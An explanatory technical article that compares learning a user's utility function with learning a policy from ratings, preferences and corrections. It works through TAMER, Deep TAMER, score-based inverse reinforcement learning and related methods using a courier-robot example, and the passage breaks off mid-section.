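# Learning a user's utility function directly from ratings and preferences, and how this compares with learning a policy

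## What is learned when an agent learns utility instead of a policy?

People often want a program to act for them in ways they can judge but cannot spell out. A passenger can recognize good driving, and a chatbot user can recognize a good answer, even if neither can write the rules for it. Researchers therefore train these programs, called agents, on feedback from users, who rate what the agent did, pick the better of two attempts, or name the action the agent should have taken.

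An agent can learn a policy or a utility function from a user's ratings and preferences. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A utility function scores situations, actions or whole courses of action by how good they are to the user. An agent with a policy just follows it, but one with a utility function still has to work out which action scores best.

### The terms, with a courier robot

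Both designs take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Suppose a robot carries parcels across a yard. Each step lowers the user's utility by 1 because it delays the parcel, and each wet tile lowers it by 3 more because the parcel may get splashed. At the gate, the robot can choose trip A, which has 4 steps and 2 wet tiles, or trip B, which has 8 steps, all dry.

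A state, s, is the agent's situation at one moment; for the courier, that means the tile it stands on and the address on the parcel. An action, a, is something the agent can do there, such as rolling one tile north. The policy is a function

π(a | s),

the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

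The reward, r(s, a), is a number for how good a single step is. For the courier it is −1 for a step onto a dry tile and −4 for a step onto a wet one. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. With γ = 1, every step counts in full, so trip A returns −10 and trip B returns −8. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −8.6 and −5.7, assuming the puddles are on the second and third tiles of trip A. With γ = 0, only the first step counts, so both trips return −1 because both start on a dry tile. The courier's user does not discount future reward, so γ is 1 from here on.

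Value is the return to expect, on average, under a given policy. It comes in a version for states and a version for actions:

V(s) = the expected G from state s when π chooses every action

Q(s, a) = the expected G from state s when the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards

The advantage is the difference between them, and measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

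Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the courier tosses a fair coin at the gate to choose between trips A and B, the value of being there is −9, the average of −10 for trip A and −8 for trip B. Trip A then has an advantage of −1 and trip B of +1. If the courier always takes trip B instead, the value rises to −8, and the advantages drop to −2 for trip A and 0 for trip B. The advantages change even though the yard, the user and the rewards stay the same, because advantages depend on the agent's current behavior as well as on the task.

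In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) defines a version of the problem that keeps the states, actions and discount factor but has no reward. Instead, the agent sees a user's preferences between trajectories, which are somewhat noisy because users make mistakes.

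### Policy, relation or utility function

Wirth and colleagues sort the methods for this problem by what the learner fits to the feedback.

An agent can learn a policy by adjusting the parameters of π(a | s) until the resulting behaviour agrees with the user's judgements. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues proposed an early method that keeps a probability distribution over policies and favours those whose trajectories are close to the ones the user preferred. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided the need for this measure by showing users trajectories from two policies and using their answers to rank the policies. However, their learner cannot reuse those answers to evaluate a new pair of policies.

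The agent can learn a relation between actions by fitting a classifier that predicts, for any state, whether the user prefers action a to action a′. It then takes the action that wins the most predicted comparisons. For the courier, the stored fact would be "at the gate, trip B beats trip A". This does not include how much better trip B is, so an agent that holds only such facts cannot weigh a slight loss in one state against a large gain in another.

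Or it can fit a utility function, which does have sizes. The function may score a state, U(s), an action in a state, U(s, a), or a complete trajectory, U(τ). In many methods the trajectory's score is the sum of the scores of its steps:

U(τ) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + …

The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected U(τ). The most common form, according to the survey, is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of the trajectory. The courier needs two of them:

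U(τ) = w₁ × (number of steps) + w₂ × (number of wet tiles)

With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −3, trip A scores −4 − 6 = −10 and trip B scores −8.

The choice among U(s), U(s, a) and U(τ) matters in practice. A score for states helps an agent choose actions only if the agent can predict where each action leads. A score for actions is ambiguous. For the first step of trip A, it could be −1, the penalty for that step alone, or −10, the penalty for everything that follows. An agent that treats long-run scores as single-step penalties and adds them up along the way counts the same puddles several times.

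After training on the same user, a policy learner has learned something like "at the gate, take the dry route", or more exactly a probability near 1 for trip B in that state. A utility learner has learned two numbers, −1 and −3. To act on them, the robot also needs a map of the yard and a procedure that finds the routes, counts their steps and puddles, and picks the route with the best total. But it can also score a route that nobody has shown the user. Wirth and colleagues consider this the main attraction of utility functions. They consider the main weakness to be that any error in the estimate passes into the behaviour.

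### A looser sense of "utility"

Decision theorists use the word "utility" more strictly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices among gambles obey a few consistency axioms, then some function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

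A learned utility function does not have to meet this standard, and Wirth and colleagues note that they may use the term differently from utility theory. The function may score a single step instead of a final outcome. It is an estimate that changes as feedback arrives or as the user's own criterion changes. It also does not have to match what the user really maximises, as long as the same policy is best under both.

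When outcomes are uncertain, a learner that ranks them correctly can still make the wrong choice. For example, a learner might have the order of the courier's trips right but the sizes of their utilities wrong, scoring trip A at −100, trip B at −8 and a trip of 4 dry steps at −4. It would correctly answer every question about which of these trips is better. But if there is an even chance that the puddles on trip A have dried, trip A is worth −7 to the user on average, the mean of −10 and −4, and beats trip B. The learner's average for trip A is −52, so it sends the robot on the longer route.

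Using a single number for utility also assumes that the user can compare any two trajectories. If a user cannot say whether a late parcel is worse than a damp one, no single score can represent their preferences.

### The same terms for a language model

In a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the state is the prompt and the text generated so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The policy is the model itself, because it computes a probability for each possible next token. Taking an action adds that token to the text, so the next state is always certain.

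A trajectory is then a complete answer. Users seldom judge single tokens, so it is common to give the last token the score of the whole answer and every other token a reward of 0. With γ = 1, the return equals that score. The value of a half-written answer is the average score it would get if the model finished it many times. If that average is 6 out of 10, and the next token commits the sentence to a falsehood and lowers the average to 4, that token has an advantage of −2. Researchers also use a simpler framing that treats the entire answer as one action, so each conversation turn is a single step.

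A utility learner in this setting trains a reward model, usually a separate neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Whatever the reward model has learned about accuracy or length is spread across its parameters, not held in two readable weights like the courier's. A policy learner has no separate reward model and directly raises the language model's probability of giving the answers users prefer.

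Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for a long time hardly anyone optimised policies directly from feedback, and that interest returned mainly with the tuning of language models. They see practical benefits in keeping the reward model separate. Developers can fit it with ordinary supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and test it on its own, and the agent can keep practising on episodes no one has labelled. These benefits help the people building the system, but they don't necessarily make the agent behave better.

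### Where the idea came from

Cobot, an early software agent that learned from many ordinary users, stored what it learned as a policy (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001). It acted on its own initiative in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, from May to October 2000. Every few minutes it chose among nine options, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or keeping quiet. Users could reward or punish it. It took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions.

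For each user, Cobot kept weights that raised or lowered the probability of each action depending on the social situation. The average reward fell over the five months, but Isbell and colleagues did not consider this a failure, because users grew bored with actions they had once liked and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. For users who showed clear preferences, Cobot learned matching behaviour. However, it had no model of why a user gave a reward, and its learning algorithm treated that reward like one from the environment.

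Agent designers also adopted numerical models of users. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, Shapiro and Gervasio (2003) started from what they called the separation hypothesis, that designers should encode what an agent may do separately from what it should prefer. In a simulated motorway, one driving program combined with four reward functions produced four distinct drivers. The "safe" driver lost reward when a collision was close. The "goldfish" driver, imagined as carrying a fishbowl, lost reward for every manoeuvre, so it changed speed and lane as little as it could.

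In those trials the designers wrote the rewards themselves. In separate work, the group already had a program called INCA that learned a utility function from a user. INCA was a scheduling assistant for hazardous-material accidents, and it adjusted its weights whenever the user picked one proposed schedule over the others. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine the two approaches, so that a passenger's "Slow down!" would raise the score of slowing down relative to cruising. They distinguished this from behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to recordings of a person at the controls.

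They also wrote that, for the agent's reward to serve the user, the agent must be able to affect the user's utility only through features that the reward takes into account. For example, if the courier's user also hates noise but the learned function has no term for it, setting the two existing weights carefully will not make the robot quiet.

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used supervised learning to fit a model of a human trainer's rewards, and had the agent choose the action the model scored highest. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues trace current methods for language models back to those proposals.

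### Ng and Russell's claim

The best-known argument for learning utility comes from a related problem, recovering a reward function by watching an agent that already behaves optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the reward function with value functions as well as policies, and called the idea a presupposition on which the whole field rests. The idea is a reason to try learning rewards, but neither statement of it is an experimental result.

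The courier robot's policy for a yard with 500 tiles and 500 possible destinations would take 250,000 entries to write out as a table, while its utility function has two numbers. If builders block part of the dry route and stretch it to 11 steps, that route's utility becomes −11, against −10 for trip A. The robot correctly switches to trip A, while the rule "take the dry route" would now give the wrong choice.

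But the comparison unfairly favors the utility learner, because it counts only the two numbers and leaves out the map and route-finder needed to use them. The policy learner also doesn't have to store a table. A policy that takes the length and wetness of each route as inputs might learn to switch at the right point.

The two numbers also have to be right. Someone who sees the user choose trip B over trip A learns only that a wet tile is worse for the user than two extra steps. An extra penalty of 2.2 fits that choice as well as the true figure of 3. With 2.2, the robot scores trip A at −8.4, so it would take that trip if the dry route grew to 9 steps. The user would still prefer the dry route, at −9 against −10. Ng and Russell knew of this difficulty and began by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, which always include one that returns zero everywhere.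 Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert it observes, as judged by the expert's own reward function, but it may not recover that function.

A reward that depends only on the current tile and action cannot express some preferences. For example, a user may dislike seeing the robot take the same route two days in a row. The reward can capture this only if the designer adds yesterday's route to the state.

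A fair test of the claim would therefore give a policy learner and a utility learner the same feedback and inputs, change the yard, and see which one the user would rather keep.

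## How are numeric ratings turned into a utility function?

The utility learner in such a test has to get its function from somewhere, and the most direct source is a user who puts numbers on what the agent did. Each rating becomes a training example with two parts: a description x of what the user rated, and the number y that the user gave it. Predicting y from x is a regression problem, a standard kind of supervised learning. The usual method is to pick the function U with the smallest average squared error over the n ratings:

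L(U) = (1/n) × [(y₁ − U(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − U(xₙ))²]

Because the errors are squared, a miss of 3 counts nine times as much as a miss of 1. When the user rates the same thing inconsistently, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the ratings. If the courier's user scores the same trip −12, −10 and −8 on three different days, that prediction is −10.

Regression does not determine what a rating refers to, so designers have to assume it. A rating of −4 given as the robot rolls into a puddle may be about that one step, the whole route the robot has started on, or something the robot did two seconds earlier. The fitted function means something different under each assumption.

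### TAMER's learning rule

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the method in full. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the agent gets no other reward. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's rating of action a in state s. In the simplest version this is a weighted sum of features f of the state and action:

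Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. It reads h, the rating the person has given since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, which is h minus the rating it had predicted for its last action.
3. It changes each weight: new w = old w + α × error × f, where α is a small number called the step size.
4. It looks at the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

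The update in step 3 is gradient descent on the squared error. The slope of (h − w·f)² with respect to w is −2 × error × f, so moving the weights in the direction of error × f makes the squared error smaller.

Suppose the courier uses the same two features as before, steps and wet tiles. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. The robot rolls onto a wet tile, with features (1, 1), and the user presses the disapproval key, worth −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1 and both weights drop to −0.5. Next the robot rolls onto a dry tile, with features (1, 0), and the user approves, worth +1. The prediction was −0.5, so the error is 1.5 and the weight on steps rises by 0.75 to 0.25. The model now predicts 0.25 for a dry step and −0.25 for a wet one, so the robot takes dry tiles where it can.

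These weights are far from the user's real ones, −1 and −3. The user praised a dry step even though every step delays the parcel. This mismatch doesn't matter for an agent that always takes the top-scoring action, and Knox and Stone require only that Ĥ rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. But it would mislead a route planner that added up the scores, because a dry detour would gain 0.25 for every extra tile.

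The agent skips the update when the user is silent, because the user may have stopped watching or been satisfied and left. If the agent treated silence as a rating of 0, the weight on dry steps would drift from 0.25 back towards 0 while nobody was watching.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is harder than TAMER's task because a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. TAMER relies on the trainer to account for delayed consequences. Someone who scolds the courier at the gate for turning towards the puddles has already thought about the rest of the trip. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) therefore describes a human rating as closer to an action value, Q(s, a), than to a reward for one step. The agent can act on the predicted rating directly, without planning ahead. But the method depends on a trainer who can foresee an action's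 consequences within a moment of seeing it, and in 2009 Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

### Ratings that arrive late

People need time to react. If several seconds pass between actions, it is clear which one a key press refers to. If the agent acts several times a second, the press comes after the agent has moved on. Knox and Stone handle this credit assignment problem with a probability density g(x) for the reaction time, meaning the delay x between an action and its rating. Suppose time step i began tᵢ seconds before the rating and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. Its credit is the area under the density between those two times:

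cᵢ = ∫ g(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

This is the probability that the rating refers to step i, so the credits add up to 1. The density is zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster than that.

In one experiment, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the density was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A step that began 0.15 seconds before the key press gets no credit. The step before it covers delays from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. This includes 0.10 of the 0.40 seconds in the allowed range, so the step gets a credit of 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each.

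The agent multiplies the features of each step by the step's credit, adds up the results, and uses this weighted sum to compute the error and update in the usual way. Knox and Stone accept that the calculation's assumption that each rating is about a single action will sometimes be wrong, but they expect the effect to be small because nearby steps share the credit. By 2012, they had changed the procedure so that each time step produces one training example, with a label that combines all the ratings credited to that step.

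### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks, with trainers who knew nothing about the agent's features or algorithm. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. The researchers told all the trainers to train for the highest game score, which the agent never received.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second and trainers could rate each placement. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game score:

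| Agent | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Policy search with a genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Policy search with the cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The two policy search methods, which learn a policy directly, finished with scores thousands of times higher than TAMER's, but they learned from exact scores over thousands of games, while TAMER had one person's key presses over a handful. The gap therefore does not show that learning a policy makes better use of a user's feedback. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. A year later, in *Training a Tetris Agent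 via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone estimated anecdotally that the final performance of an improved version was five to ten times the earlier level, which would still be only a few hundred lines.

Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The agents chose an action every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone compared them with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learner, one tuned for total reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for five episodes and then performed about equally well. Over all 20 episodes, they took less total time than either version. Results varied by trainer, and the agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes.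 The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum works only if someone has designed good features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the game screen as input. They used the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can spin it once as it rolls. The state was the last two screen images, or 51,200 numbers.

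A few minutes of ratings cannot train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of it in advance on images of random play, which required no human feedback. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. They then kept the encoder fixed and used it to reduce the 51,200 numbers to 100. The ratings had to train only a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions.

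For each pair of an action and a rating, the loss is

loss = c × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where c is the action's credit, again the area under a distribution of delays. This differs slightly from the TAMER rule. Suppose a rating of +1 gives equal credit to two actions. TAMER compares the rating with the average prediction for the two, so predictions of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1. Deep TAMER pulls each prediction towards 1 separately. An action that only happened to be nearby also gets praise, and other ratings have to correct this.

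Deep TAMER also reuses its ratings by storing each one in a replay buffer, together with the actions it might refer to. The network trains on each new rating as soon as it arrives, and on a random sample from the buffer every 10 time steps. Trainers gave a rating about once every 25 time steps, so most updates used stored ratings. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 ratings.

Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes. By the end, they also passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. Nine people who used the original TAMER on the same screen images did not get a useful policy, and neither did two deep reinforcement learners in the same 15 minutes.

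The agents did worse when the assumed delay between action and rating followed a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested for reaction times than when it followed a uniform distribution reaching back 4 seconds. Trainers had tended to wait until the pins fell before rating, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution puts only about 1% of the credit on actions more than 2 seconds old, while the uniform one puts about half there. So the right delay depends on when the result of an action becomes visible as well as on how fast people react. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, in which the falling pins make each throw easy to judge. Ratings may be less useful in tasks without such a moment.

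In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers hover a mouse over a scale to give a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. *GUIDE* assigns each rating to a single step, using the same constant delay for everyone. It treats the rating as an ordinary reward, adds it to the reward from the game and trains a reinforcement learner to maximise the total over time. TAMER instead assumes that the trainer has already taken the future into account. A second network in *GUIDE* learns by regression to predict the trainer's ratings and supplies them after the trainer leaves. Fifty people trained agents on three games, and with 10 minutes of feedback the success rate was up to 30% higher than for the same learner without human ratings.

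### Scores for whole trips

Users often find it easier to judge a finished attempt than each step. The learner then has a label only for the sum, and has to work out how much each part contributed. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is still ordinary regression if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let φ(s) be the features of a state. The discounted total of the features along a trajectory is

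μ(τ) = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

and the trajectory's return is w·μ(τ), the same weights applied to the totals. The learner therefore looks for the weights that minimise the squared differences between the users' scores and w·μ(τ). With enough varied trajectories, linear algebra gives the answer in one step.

For the courier, the totals are simple counts. If the user scores trip A (4 steps, 2 wet tiles) at −10 and trip B (8 dry steps) at −8, the weights must satisfy two equations:

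4w₁ + 2w₂ = −10

8w₁ = −8

The second equation gives w₁ = −1, and substituting this into the first gives w₂ = −3. The learner recovers both weights even though the user never rated an individual step or puddle. Knowing only that the user chose trip B over trip A was not enough to determine these weights.

Real scores contain errors. Suppose the user also scores a third trip, with 6 steps and 1 wet tile, and gives it −6 instead of the −9 that the true weights imply. No pair of weights now fits all three scores exactly. Least squares gives −0.875 per step and −2.75 per wet tile, which predicts −9, −7 and −8 for the three trips. The errors are 1, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 6, compared with 9 for the true weights. The error in the third score changes both weights, but trip B still has a higher predicted score than trip A.

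A lack of variety in the rated trips can do more damage than noise in the ratings. If half the tiles on every trip were wet, scores of −10 for a 4-step trip and −20 for an 8-step trip would fit weights of −1 per step and −3 per puddle, but also −2.5 per step and nothing for puddles. A robot using the second set of weights would avoid a long dry route even if the user preferred it to a short wet one. Rating more trips with half their tiles wet would not show which weights are right.

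El Asri and colleagues point out that skipping the regression and giving the whole score as a reward at the end of the trip fails when different trajectories finish in the same state. Both of the courier's trips end at the same door, and a reward attached to the door cannot be both −10 and −8. Language models don't have this problem because their final state contains the whole answer.

The same team proved that the expected squared error of the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of scored trajectories. They assume that the user's real utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that the scoring errors average out to zero. The second assumption would fail if the user's standards changed. The error bound grows with the variance of the scoring errors, and also when the rated trajectories vary too little, as with the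 courier's half-wet trips. A similar bound on the value the agent loses by acting on the learned reward has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so small errors in the reward may matter much more in long tasks.

El Asri and colleagues ran simulations on randomly generated tasks with 100 states, using scores rounded to whole numbers. The learned policy's loss fell towards zero as the number of scored trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000, even though a random policy had produced all the trajectories. To find out when scoring is worth the effort, they compared it with inverse reinforcement learning from unscored demonstrations. With 500 trajectories, Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in at least about 80% of states, while a newer algorithm required about 55%. Scores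 are therefore most useful when nobody can demonstrate the task well.

The team then applied the method to a telephone-style assistant that negotiates appointments. Real users had held 1,734 conversations with such a system and rated them from 1 to 10. From these ratings the researchers fitted a model that scores a conversation by its length, its speech recognition problems and how well it completed the task. They used this model to score simulated conversations, learned a reward from those scores, and trained a policy on the reward. With 1,500 scored conversations, the policy reached an average score of 8.446, against 8.266 for a handwritten one. Conversations shortened from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but the measure of task completion fell from 0.878 to 0.790. The researchers evaluated the policy with the same model that had provided the training scores, and no new users rated the conversations.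 The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a policy that scores well on a model of users' ratings, but not whether people would have liked the shorter, less successful conversations.

### Choosing what the user should rate

Since variety matters, an agent might try to produce the trajectories it would learn most from if the user scored them. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, 2016) proves that finding an optimal policy for this is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The agent can instead pick the most useful trajectories from those it has already produced.

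In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used a Gaussian process to turn ratings into a utility function for a robot hand learning to grasp. A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives each attempt an expected rating and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The predictions depend mainly on a measure of similarity between attempts. An attempt that resembles a rated one gets a similar predicted rating with low uncertainty, and an unfamiliar attempt gets the default prediction with high uncertainty.

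Suppose that ratings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 before any feedback, and that the user's scoring error has a standard deviation of 5. The user rates one grasp +10. If the robot repeats that exact grasp, the model predicts 8, because part of the rating may have been error, and the uncertainty drops from 10 to about 4.5. For a grasp that is half as similar, it predicts 4 with an uncertainty of about 8.9. For a completely different grasp, it predicts 0 and the uncertainty is still 10.

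The robot alternates between practicing and asking for ratings. It makes a batch of attempts, and a search rule selects a promising one. The robot asks for a rating only if the model's uncertainty about that attempt, divided by the standard deviation of the user's error, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 in the example, it would ask about the half-similar grasp (a ratio of 1.8) but not about the repeated one (0.9). It keeps asking until the selected attempt already has a rating or has a ratio below the threshold. Then a policy search algorithm improves the policy, using the predicted ratings as rewards. In a simulated reaching task, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions with only a moderate loss in performance.

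The model's input also matters. Daniel and colleagues used a model that predicts ratings from a few measurements of an attempt's outcome instead of from the controller's parameters. In the reaching task, the controller had 100 parameters and the outcome had 5 numbers. A method that predicted ratings directly from the 100 parameters had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

On the real robot, the outcome was the force at each fingertip. An expert gave ratings between −1,000 and 1,000 as the hand learned to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 attempts and learned a successful grasp. It needed 6 ratings in one trial and 12 in another. In the remaining trial, a thumb joint broke, and the robot requested more ratings, 27 in all, as it searched for a different grasp. With a simple handwritten reward based on total force, the robot also learned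 to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. The robot later learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings from one box trial.

Three trials with one kind of object are a small test, and the low numbers depend on features that already captured most of what made a grasp good. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) later added another rule for choosing questions, expected policy divergence, and tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

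### Numeric ratings in 2025 and 2026

Recommender systems collect numeric ratings on the largest scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers from randomly chosen viewers, who rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for who gets the survey and who responds. It then reduces them to two classes, which simplifies the model and removes some noise, and fits a small model that predicts the probability that a viewer is satisfied. The inputs are predictions that the main ranking system already makes, such as the probability of a like, so the model can use a small number of survey answers to estimate satisfaction with videos that nobody has rated. With only two classes, the model cannot learn how much better a 5 is than a 4 if both count as satisfied.

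The model identified viewers' interests with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the earlier rule of thumb. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Facebook's ranking formula combines the survey score with other inputs, so the video with the highest predicted satisfaction may not come first.

In robotics, reward models are often trained without ratings from people. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used Google's Gemini to rate recordings of a robot arm sweeping a bowl, opening a drawer and picking up a banana. People had controlled the arm for 50 demonstrations of each task, but Gemini supplied all the ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings then provided the rewards for learning a policy.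 The reward models listed in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) mostly learn from other labels, such as how far a task has progressed, how much time remains and whether the attempt succeeded. These labels take little work to collect because a recording of a successful attempt supplies most of them. They measure whether the robot finishes the task, but not whether the user liked how it did so.

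Researchers still use live human ratings to train game-playing agents, though not always as regression targets. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings given by the 50 GUIDE trainers and found that nearly identical behaviour often got very different ratings at different times. They converted the ratings into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart and trained the reward model on those comparisons.

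Developers of language models commonly collect comparisons from the start. For instance, the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives each answer a single number, as a regression model would, but it learned from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt.

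## How are preferred actions and comparisons turned into a utility function?

A user who gives no numerical ratings can still tell the courier which trip it should have taken, or which of two trips was better. The learner treats these answers as inequalities between utilities instead of target values, and searches for a utility function that satisfies as many of them as possible.

### When the user names the best action

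Suppose the user says that the right action in state s was a\*. The utility function should then satisfy

U(s, a\*) > U(s, a) for every other action a

A lead of a billionth would be enough, so designers use a loss that asks for more. The hinge loss demands a fixed lead, called the margin, over the best-scoring alternative a′. With a margin of 1, it is

loss = max(0, 1 + U(s, a′) − U(s, a\*))

The softmax likelihood treats the user's statement as a random choice that favours high utilities:

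P(a\* | s) = exp(ηU(s, a\*)) / [the sum of exp(ηU(s, a)) over all actions a]

loss = −log P(a\* | s)

Here η is a positive number that is larger for a more consistent user, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the courier can also take trip C, with 6 steps and 1 wet tile. The true utilities are −10 for A, −8 for B and −9 for C, and the user picks B. A learner that estimates the extra penalty for a wet tile as 2.2 instead of 3 scores the trips at −8.4, −8 and −8.2. B leads C by 0.2, so the hinge loss is 0.8. With the true weights, the lead is 1 and the hinge loss is 0. The softmax loss, with η = 1, is 0.91 for the wrong weights and 0.41 for the true ones.

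If the learner doubles both true weights, the hinge loss stays at 0 but the softmax loss falls to 0.14. If the user always chose B, the softmax loss would keep falling as the weights grew. Designers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights. They also do this with the hinge loss, because the learner could otherwise reach any margin by scaling up a tiny difference in utility. The softmax formula contains only the product of η and U, so the learner cannot tell from choices alone whether a user is erratic with strong preferences or steady with mild ones.

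Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, used the softmax to learn from an imperfect demonstrator. They defined U as an action's value under the best policy and estimated the reward function and η together. In their simulations, the resulting policies scored significantly higher than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function.

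### Structured classification

The softmax formula gives a probability for each action in each state, so it is also a policy. A classifier trained with either loss may learn only which action is preferred in each state, and its scores need not be meaningful outside those choices.

Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, found a way to make the classifier's weights define a reward function. They score an action by what follows it:

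score(s, a) = w·μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the feature expectation, the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows the expert's policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the score is the action's value under the expert's policy, so the weights that make the expert's actions score highest are the weights of a reward function. For the courier, these are again the penalties per step and per wet tile.

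Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is close to optimal for the learned reward if the classifier makes few mistakes and the estimates of μ are good. The guarantee weakens quickly in long tasks because the bound multiplies the classifier's error rate by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 when γ is 0.9. At that γ, an error rate of 1% allows a shortfall of at least 1.8 times the largest single-step reward.

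Recordings of an expert do not show what would have followed the other actions. Klein and colleagues assumed that taking any other action only delays the expert's action by one step, which multiplies μ by γ. The proof does not cover this shortcut, but it worked in their test on a simulated three-lane motorway. With about 10 recorded steps of expert driving, the method did better than an ordinary classifier with 400 steps. With about 100, it matched Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The classifier is a policy learner trained on the same recordings, but the utility learner had an advantage in this comparison because Klein and colleagues computed the best policy for its reward, while the classifier had no planning step.

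### When the user corrects a trajectory

People often cannot name the best action. A robot arm with seven joints can move a knife across a counter in countless ways, and a user may see only that the knife should stay further from the flowers. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, asked users for any trajectory slightly better than the one the robot proposed. The robot scores trajectories with a weighted sum of features φ, and after each correction it updates the weights:

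new w = old w + φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(proposed trajectory)

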